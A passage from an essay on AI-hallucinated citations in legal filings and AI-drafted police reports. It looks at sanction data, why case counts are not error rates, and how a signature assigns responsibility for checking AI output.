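The financial penalties may be too small to do that. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, counted 587 American entries involving lawyers in Charlotin's database in October 2026. Courts imposed a professional sanction in 116 of these (20%). Payments of more than $1 appeared in 158 entries (27%), with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204. Some of these payments covered the other side's legal fees.

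Suppose that one unchecked brief in five contains an invented citation, and that half of those briefs end up in the database. Both numbers are made up. Using the median, the expected payment for filing a brief unchecked is roughly:

0.2 × 0.5 × 0.27 × $3,000 = $81

Checking 20 citations at five minutes each takes 100 minutes, which is worth more than $81 to most lawyers. The calculation leaves out embarrassment and lost clients, which probably deter lawyers more than the fines do. Some courts also go beyond fines. *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use* (So, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the European Court of Human Rights banned a lawyer whose submission was full of inaccuracies and citation mistakes.

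Lawyers who miss these errors often say they had no time to check, and *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) cites several who told courts this. The paper also points out that when a lawyer skips the check, opposing lawyers, clerks and judges have to do it. In that case, signing makes the lawyer responsible for citations that other people have to check.

### A count of invented citations is not a rate

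*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives the latest count, 2,334 cases worldwide as of 23 November 2026. The quarterly numbers fell during the year, from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin mostly credits better AI tools. If he is right, the fall is not evidence that lawyers are checking more carefully. Similarly, fewer corrections in an edit log may only mean that the drafts have improved.

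Part of the fall may also disappear as Charlotin finds more cases. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025, so about 230 of the 944 must have entered the database later. The third-quarter figure would need to grow by 23% to match the current figure for the first quarter.

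The number of documented cases doesn't show how often lawyers file invented citations. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026) compares about 955 documented American cases with roughly 40 million filed since January 2023, or one in 42,000. That is reassuring about courts as a whole, but nobody knows how many of the 40 million involved AI, or how many invented citations went unnoticed. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) observes that we see only the cases where someone got caught and the court reported it.

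Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves doesn't isolate the effect of professional liability. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists people without a lawyer in 64% of its British entries and lawyers in 18%. Liability might explain the gap, but so might legal training, database subscriptions or how often each group uses AI. Lee warns against treating the figures as error rates.

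Researchers have found a better method for scientific papers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) examines whole collections of papers and counts the citations that match no known work. Some citations failed to match before language models existed, because of typing mistakes and gaps in databases. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* treats that earlier share as a baseline:

estimated share of invented citations = unmatched share now − unmatched share before language models

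The same method could test whether a duty to verify works. In late May 2026, according to the UNC Law Library, Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules to require people who file documents to verify that the legal authorities in them exist and are accurately cited. Researchers could take random samples of filings from Florida and a similar state without such a rule, before and after the change. If the duty makes lawyers check, the estimated share of filings with faulty citations should fall more in Florida than in the other state.

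However, checking whether a case exists would no longer be enough. Elrod notes that the errors are now often false quotations or false statements of law attributed to real cases. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware case in which a lawyer corrected a brief containing invented quotations by removing the quotation marks, but left the inaccurate account of the cases in place.

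### What a signature can add

A signature at least shows people whom to question. The judges in *Fletcher* asked the lawyer how she had verified her brief, and when she described no steps, they concluded that she had taken none. In court, a defence lawyer can likewise question a police officer about a report. Such questioning may expose poor review only after it has done harm, but if nobody had signed the report, the defence would have no one to question.

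The person can also refuse to sign. Draft One lets officers discard a draft, and Axon advises them to do so if revising it would take longer than writing the report themselves. Clinicians discard many AI drafts too. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, have refused to accept any police narrative written with AI assistance. Refusal is a form of control, as long as employers give staff enough time to write the text themselves.

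Signers may also have information the model lacks. Draft One works from audio, so a draft can't mention a knife that nobody spoke about unless the officer adds it. Axon's *FAQ* lists the kinds of information officers may add, including items found at the scene and descriptions of vehicles. Axon's *Detailed Description of Use Case* says that officers also routinely make stylistic and formatting edits. These descriptions don't show how often officers correct false statements.

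Moving responsibility can be useful if it goes to whoever is best placed to prevent the mistake. According to Brinsa, the Delaware lawyer led the AI subcommittee at a firm that already had rules on AI and had trained over 200 staff. The judge did not penalize the firm but made the lawyer pay $2,500 himself, which seems fair because he could have prevented the mistake by opening the cases. But if an officer misses an error because the department never gave them access to the video, the department should bear much of the blame.

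Stanley suggests giving officers more control over the police reports they sign by having them first record a spoken account of the incident. Software would transcribe and tidy the account, and the department would keep the recording with the report. The officer would supply the content before seeing any AI text, and anyone who doubted a sentence could compare it with what the officer said. Draft One can already write a report from an officer's narration alone, but it doesn't keep the narration.
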